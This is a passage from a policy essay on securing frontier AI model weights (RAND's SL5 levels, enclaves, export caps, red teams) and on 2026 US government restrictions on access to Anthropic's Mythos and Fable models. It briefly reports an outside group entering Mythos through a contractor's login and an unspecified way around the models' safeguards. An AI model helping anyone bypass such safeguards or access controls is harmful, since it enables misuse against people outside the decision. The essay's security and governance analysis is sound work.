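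The cap on outgoing data should cause evaluators much less trouble. RAND suggests that at most 50 gigabytes a month should leave a completely isolated network. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers a day, each 2,000 tokens long at about four bytes per token, would export 160 megabytes over 20 working days. More than 300 such evaluators could fit under the cap, though RAND also wants several people to approve every transfer, which would be slow. A public service sending a million tokens a second would reach the monthly cap in about three and a half hours.

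Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. An evaluator who wanted to read the reasoning would have to do so inside the enclave or persuade the developer to make an exception. She also could not take out the terabyte of raw activations in the earlier example, because the transfer would take 20 months at RAND's rate. She would have to analyse them where the weights are stored, which was already advisable in that example for other reasons.

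### Two versions of SL5

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect the developer's model to earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers' questions, so it makes sense to cut it off from the public. Outsiders would then lose convenient access to the model that governments and auditors most want to examine, and they could not regain it by waiting for a public release.

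RAND's version would allow more outside use. RAND expects even public services to run at SL5, using tamperproof devices that hold the weights and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. Nobody with access to such a device could make it output the weights, so the developer could let outsiders send it prompts over an ordinary connection. White-box work would be harder, because the device would block many of the programs evaluators want to run. RAND knew of no working device in 2024 and listed many unsolved design problems, including how to stop someone from reconstructing weights from the results of fine-tuning.

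In 2024 RAND also thought that SL5 was not yet possible. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. This technology includes "data diodes", which let data flow in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so their first users would probably be government agencies.

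Both versions keep a role for outsiders. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants a first-rate external team to attack the developer's defences, with access to its system designs and employee logins so that the team can imitate a disloyal insider. At SL4 the team should have experience with foreign intelligence services. SL4 also bars third parties from the weights, so the team must try to break in but may not keep anything it reaches. Outside checks would be especially useful under the SL5 Task Force's draft, which lets a company's own security chief certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

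No leading developer appears to claim that it has reached SL5. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not mean their companies have adopted it. The most specific public claim mentioned earlier was Google's 2025 statement that it had aligned one model with SL2. The American government's standards are also at an early stage. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) included separate talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from CAISI. A few days later, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as a draft for public comment.

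Developers will probably need the state's help to strengthen security further. A government vetting someone can lawfully see information that a private company cannot, and the strongest American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws to vet staff well enough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Such help would give officials a legitimate say in who works near the weights, but would not by itself give them a reason to decide who may send prompts.

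### The White House objects to 70 more companies

The government's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned the use of models through prompts. In April, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic proposed to add about 70 more. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed this because officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use.

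The first reason is serious because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and an online group had already got into it through a contractor's login. But the 70 companies would have had remote access, not copies of the weights. On the made-up figures used earlier, increasing the number of parties with remote access from 50 to 120 makes a stolen login much more likely but adds less than one percentage point to the yearly risk of weight theft. The White House's case was therefore reasonable if its concern was stolen logins, but weak if it was worried about the weights.

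Even when weighing only misuse, the government had to consider what the extra companies would do with the model. A company outside Glasswing may take longer to fix flaws in its own software, and a thief with another capable model may find them first. Strict limits on each account would have reduced the danger of misuse without turning all 70 companies away.

The second reason was computing power, which is unrelated to theft or misuse. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic said that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional users with the government. Anthropic knew its own capacity better than the officials did, but it also wanted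 to expand the programme. If the officials were worried about slow service, guaranteeing government users a share of the computing power would have solved the problem without keeping anyone out.

### The June order on foreign nationals

On June 12 the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said the order cited national security without giving specific details of the concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

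The order was aimed at foreigners, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), because it had never needed to know them. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, until the government withdrew the order.

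*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. American export rules have long counted releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order covered people in Anthropic's own offices.

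The government was reportedly concerned that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which is a problem of misuse, not weight theft. Fable 5 was already public, and customers used it by sending prompts to Anthropic's servers, so they had no copy of the weights to steal. Banning foreign users also does not fix the safeguards, because the same method works for Americans and a foreign criminal can use an American's account. Disabling the affected abilities for everyone until Anthropic had fixed the fault would have addressed the problem more directly.

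The ban on foreign employees is easier to connect with weight theft, because some of them may have had access to the weights. But a government worried about theft would want to restrict who can read or copy the weights, whatever their nationality. Stopping an engineer from prompting a model that millions of people could use the day before does little to protect the weights. The ban may also have kept some of the people who maintain the safeguards from working on the repair.

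OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the government had approved. Unlike the June order, which excluded a whole class of people, this at least let officials consider each customer. The government also decided before customers had access, so a firm it had not approved did not lose a service it was using, and its exclusion would have attracted much less attention.

A list of approved customers can limit misuse if officials know something about applicants that the developer doesn't, for instance that a foreign intelligence service controls one of them. The list adds little protection for weights that stay on the developer's servers.

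### More access for the state

While the government was restricting other users, its own agencies were gaining access. By mid-April several of them wanted to use Mythos, and the White House was negotiating terms with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The "blacklist" was the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. It did so after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the label, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

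The dispute shows why a state may reasonably object to its army relying on remote access, which a private company can switch off. The obvious alternative is to demand a copy of the weights, but that increases the risk of theft, as described earlier.

In June the president issued an executive order on voluntary government review of new models before their release. Developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, some of which may involve classified networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was already using Mythos, wanted access to all frontier models.

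The NSA is well qualified for this role because it knows a great deal about how states attack computer systems and can test a model against secrets that no private evaluator may see. But it also breaks into foreign systems, and a flaw in widely used software is most useful for that before anyone fixes it. The NSA should therefore not be the only body that advises on how many companies may use a model to find such flaws. There appears to be no public evidence that its interest in unfixed flaws influenced the objection to expanding Glasswing.

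A legally voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. After the June export order, every developer knew that the government could make a company withdraw a major product immediately. A developer may well agree to an early review, and to any informal conditions attached to it, to avoid a worse outcome later.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has sued over the rules of the review. Some of the secrecy around the White House's vetting framework is justified, since a full list of the dangerous abilities that officials test for could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the tests. That reason doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, including who decides, how long the decision may take, and how a developer or a rejected customer can challenge it.

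### Who chooses, and who is left out

These measures excluded different groups. The objection to expanding Glasswing affected about 70 companies that Anthropic was willing to admit. The June order most directly affected foreign users. Anthropic described it as covering any foreign national and mentioned no exception for allied governments. Read literally, it would have stopped the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the world's most experienced evaluators, from testing either model. It would also have excluded foreign employees of American evaluation firms.

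An early government review gives independent auditors no right to see a model, and the agency's findings may be secret. A developer could publicly cite that review as a reason to refuse access to anyone else. But the agency may care mostly about weapons and hacking, while an independent auditor may also check whether the company keeps its promises or hides failures from the government.

There is a good argument for giving the government some role in choosing who may use a model that can break into computer networks. A developer has a commercial interest in admitting customers, and it may be unable to tell an honest firm from a front for a foreign state, which intelligence agencies can sometimes do. If a stolen login leads to an attack on a hospital or a power grid, the damage falls on people who had no part in the developer's decision, so it is reasonable for an elected government to have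 a say. Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The opposing argument is that the government is not a neutral gatekeeper. In April it was using Mythos while objecting to more users, partly because it wanted the computing power for itself. It had also punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses, which makes it harder for other developers to treat its security decisions as purely technical. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives "a huge amount of power" to the agency that negotiates the contract. Developers that also depend on the government for vetting and encryption will find it harder to refuse its demands.

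Letting officials choose who gets access also does little about the earlier fear that a few people could use a powerful model to seize power. If they admit the NSA but exclude foreign institutes and private auditors, there could be fewer people able to raise the alarm.

The government's conduct in 2026 gives both sides some support. Fear of misuse was a sound reason for caution over Mythos, and the withdrawal of the June order shows that officials could change course. But one of the two reasons for opposing the Glasswing expansion was a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic received no details of the concern behind the June order. This record makes a stronger case for letting officials help choose users than for the way they did it. They could have named the harm they feared, set an end date for each restriction and let an excluded party appeal to someone outside the agencies that use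 the model, all without revealing a secret test or weakening protection for the weights.
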